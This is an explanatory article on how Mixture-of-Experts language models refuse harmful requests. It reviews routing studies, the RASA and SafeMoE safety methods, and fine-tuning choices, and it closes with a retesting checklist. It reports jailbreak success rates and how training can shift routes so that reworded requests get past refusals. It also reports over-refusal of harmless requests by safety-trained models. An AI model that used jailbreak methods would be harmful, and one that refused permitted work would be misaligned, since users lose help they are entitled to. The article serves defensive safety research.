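A Mixture-of-Experts model's refusals have two possible explanations, which make different predictions. One is that the router sends harmful and harmless requests to different experts, and the experts that receive the harmful ones produce the refusal. The other is that harmful requests follow the usual routes for their topic, and the refusal comes from attention and the computation of the experts on those routes.

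| Test | Refusal depends on the route | Refusal depends on the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic | Clearly different experts | Mostly the same experts |
| Refusing and complying with the same request | Clearly different experts | Mostly the same experts |
| Changing the routes but not the weights | Refusals change a lot | Refusals change little |

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran the first two tests in *RARE*. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the routing probabilities differed. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

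| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Refusing and complying with the same harmful request, three models | 0.005–0.043 |
| Refusing two different harmful requests, same three models | 0.031–0.349 |
| The same coding or translation request, with and without a prefix that induces refusal | 0.010–0.035 |
| A coding request and a translation request | 0.415 |
| A harmful request and a harmless rewrite of it | 0.101 |
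| Two different harmful requests | 0.236 |

In each of the three models, changing the request altered the routes 6 to 26 times as much as changing the answer from refusal to compliance. This favours the second explanation, though some of the comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. In the refusal-prefix comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured only the request's tokens, which were the same in both versions, and token identity alone predicts many routes. The translation requests were between Cherokee and English, which is very unlike code.

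Rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones also changed the routing noticeably. For example, a request about how to steal someone's identity was paired with one about how to get a legal identity. The average divergence within such pairs was over 40 per cent of that between unrelated harmful requests. The router may respond to harmful intent, or just to the changed words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out experts associated with particular behaviours.

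If the first explanation were right, an overseer could use routes to spot harmful requests before the model answered. If the second is right, the routes mostly reveal the topic. Suppose a service receives 200 questions about poisons, of which 4 are malicious. A monitor that detected the topic perfectly would flag all 200, and 98 per cent of its alarms would be false. On current evidence, routes are a poor detector of harmful intent, but they are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts.

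### When safety training changes the routes

Safety training can make refusals depend on which experts handle a request, even if they don't normally. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an alignment shortcut. When safety training can change every parameter, it can reduce harmful answers by sending harmful requests to experts that already tend to refuse. The experts that produced the harmful answers remain unchanged, and a differently worded request may reach them again.

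To test this, they recorded the original OLMoE model's routes on jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. They made safety-trained copies use the same routes while reading the prompts. In copies trained by full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, this reduced the share of safe answers from 99–100 per cent to 54–61 per cent. The original model's share was 10–47 per cent, depending on the kind of jailbreak, so roughly a quarter to a half of the improvement remained. In copies trained with the researchers' own method, RASA, the share fell only to 94–96 per cent.

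This is the best direct evidence for the shortcut, but the comparison favours RASA. RASA's routes were already much closer to the original ones, so restoring the originals changed less. Full fine-tuning also badly damaged the models in general. In related tests, fully fine-tuned OLMoE models refused 72 to 100 per cent of harmless requests that sound risky, and one solved only about 1 per cent of school mathematics problems. Restoring the original routes on harmless prompts too would show whether doing so damages all kinds of answers.

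RASA trains the experts and the router separately:

1. It pairs each harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. It keeps a pair only if the model currently refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak.
2. For each expert, it subtracts how often the expert runs on the plain versions from how often it runs on the jailbreaks. An expert that runs 20 per cent of the time on jailbreaks and 8 per cent on plain requests scores 0.12. The method selects the experts with the highest scores, about 10 to 15 per cent of the total.
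3. With the router and all other experts frozen, it trains the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks. Another language model writes varied refusals, so that the experts don't just memorise one phrase.
4. With all the experts frozen, it trains the router to give jailbreaks routing probabilities closer to those of the plain requests.
5. It repeats the process for three rounds, checking the pairs again each time.

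Liang and colleagues tested the method on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. The table shows results for OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B after training on three kinds of jailbreak together. The first row is the average across those three kinds, measured on harmful requests that were not used in training. The second row is the average across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and truthfulness.

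| | OLMoE before | OLMoE after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to jailbreaks | 27% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| General ability | 45% | 48% | 75% | 77% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17% | 24% | 5% | 24% |

General ability held up. The researchers don't claim that it improved, and the training contained nothing that would teach it. The main drawback was over-refusal, which rose almost fivefold in Qwen3. Mixtral similarly gave at least 97 per cent safe answers, with about 19 per cent over-refusal. Protection was weaker in conversations of several turns. When an attacker adapted during the conversation, answers were safe only 45 to 55 per cent of the time, even with a version of RASA extended for this purpose.

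### How localised the repair is

Liang and colleagues also argue that the selected experts are responsible for the improvement. Restoring those experts' original weights cut safe answers from 100 to 31 per cent, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts cut them only to 92 per cent. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had no training to undo. Copying the trained experts into the original model is a better test. This raised safe answers from 10 to 74 per cent without changing the routers' weights, which shows that the experts' own computation can produce much of the refusal.

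The selected group is also larger than "a few experts". In OLMoE, RASA trained between 234 and 265 different experts for each kind of jailbreak, and 86 to 96 per cent of them were in the first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts, so RASA trained at least 79 per cent of them, which is closer to retraining the early layers than to repairing a few experts. When the researchers averaged the scores over all batches before ranking the experts, the top 128 were spread almost evenly over all 16 layers.

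Training the same number of random experts also stopped the kind of jailbreak used in training almost every time. However, those models refused harmless requests more often than RASA's did, by 22 to 72 percentage points. Refusal can apparently be trained into almost any part of the model, so choosing the experts carefully seems to matter more for keeping the model useful than for teaching it to refuse.

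### Preserving safety during later fine-tuning

A model that passes its safety tests may change when a customer fine-tunes it for a new task. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how far fine-tuning moves the routes of harmful requests. Their measure of drift is the KL divergence between the router's probabilities before and after:

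$$d = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p_i is the original probability of expert i, and q_i is its probability after fine-tuning. If a layer's probabilities move from (0.61, 0.22, 0.14, 0.03) to (0.58, 0.25, 0.14, 0.03), the drift is 0.003. If they move instead to (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05), the drift is 0.23.

Routing drift and unsafe answers rose together during fine-tuning, even on data with no harmful examples. The correlation is weak evidence that drift causes unsafe answers, because both tend to grow as training goes on. Kim and colleagues' method, SafeMoE, is a stronger test because it limits drift directly. Before fine-tuning, it records the original model's routing probabilities on 100 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning then proceeds normally, except that a few extra steps after each pass through the data reduce drift on those instructions.

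After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, eight models gave unsafe answers to between 37 and 84 per cent of harmful requests. With SafeMoE, the range was 0 to 17 per cent. On a summarising task, OLMoE's unsafe answers fell from 62 to 5 per cent, while its task score fell only from 49.3 to 48.9. SafeMoE's extra steps added about 2 per cent to training time.

This shows that the penalty works, but not that the routes alone are responsible. The extra steps can change any trainable parameter, including those in attention and the experts. To keep a later router's probabilities steady, training also has to preserve part of the vector that reaches it, and that part may contain information the experts need in order to refuse.

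SafeMoE preserves the routes of a model that is already safe, along with any weaknesses it has, whereas RASA tries to remove weaknesses. When Liang and colleagues used SafeMoE against jailbreaks, the average share of OLMoE's answers that were safe rose only from 27 to 34 per cent, which is unsurprising because SafeMoE was designed for a different purpose. The two papers also use "safety-critical experts" in nearly opposite senses. SafeMoE uses the term for the experts that run when an aligned model handles a harmful request, while RASA uses it for those that run more often when a jailbreak succeeds.

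The papers also point to different layers of the same model. In OLMoE, drift from fine-tuning was greatest in the upper layers, and applying SafeMoE to only the upper half protected the model about as well as applying it everywhere. RASA's experts were mostly in the first four layers. This is probably because rewording a request changes the routes from the first layers, while the effects of fine-tuning build up from layer to layer. Where researchers locate safety in a model therefore depends on which change they study.

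### What parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes

Most customers don't retrain a whole model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. In LoRA, the most common method, each chosen weight matrix W becomes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and α sets the size of the update. An expert matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 × 768 entries, or about 1.57 million. With a rank of 1, A and B have only 2,048 + 768 = 2,816 entries between them. Adding such a pair to all three matrices of all 6,144 experts takes about 52 million trainable parameters, less than 0.2 per cent of the model.

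In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can attach these additions to attention, the experts, the router or some combination. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the options in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* by training three models for mathematics or for classifying users' intentions. The last two columns show the average change, in points, on two tests, one of general knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions.

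| Parts trained | Score on the new task | Knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 68.6% | -3.3 | -3.6 |
| Experts and router | 68.1% | -2.0 | -3.6 |
| Attention and experts | 67.0% | -1.8 | -1.0 |
| Attention | 61.7% | -10.4 | -7.9 |

Training the experts alone gave the best task score, though training the attention layers as well preserved more of the model's other abilities. Small updates to each expert's own matrices scored 68.5 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for a separate small network alongside each expert. A load-balancing loss didn't help on the new tasks. With a weight of 0.1, it cut the average score from 68.5 to 58.6 per cent, probably because a narrow task doesn't require equal use of every expert.

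These tests measured ability, not safety, so they don't show which option best preserves refusals. Freezing the router doesn't guarantee stable routes, because changes to one layer can alter routing in later layers. A developer who has trained "only the experts" or "only attention" still needs to check the routes.

### A checklist for altered models

The studies above cover fine-tuning. Pruning and quantisation require the same caution, because pruning can ruin one ability while the average score looks acceptable, as happened with coding in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

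1. Before changing the model, save its answers and routes on a fixed set of harmful requests, harmless requests on the same topics, and ordinary tasks.
2. Retest the exact copy that users will get after every round of fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation, even if the new training data was harmless. Use several hundred prompts, because a small set can easily miss rare failures.
3. Report refusals of harmful requests next to refusals of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first measure. If over-refusal rises from 5 to 24 per cent, as it did in Qwen3, the developer should decide openly whether the added safety is worth it.
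4. Include kinds of harmful request that the safety training didn't use, and conversations of several turns. Have a second judge, human or automatic, mark a sample of the answers. When Liang and colleagues did this with a second language model, the two judges agreed on 92 to 95 per cent of cases.
5. Measure route drift on the saved prompts. A large drift is a reason to test more thoroughly, but a small one doesn't show that the model is safe, because the experts' computation may have changed along the same routes.
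6. After a safety repair, run the repaired model with the original model's routes, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. If refusals of harmful requests collapse while ordinary answers stay good, the repair depends on the new routes. The developer should then train the experts with the router frozen and repeat the test. If ordinary answers get worse too, the forced routes are damaging the model in general, and the test can't show whether the repair is sound.
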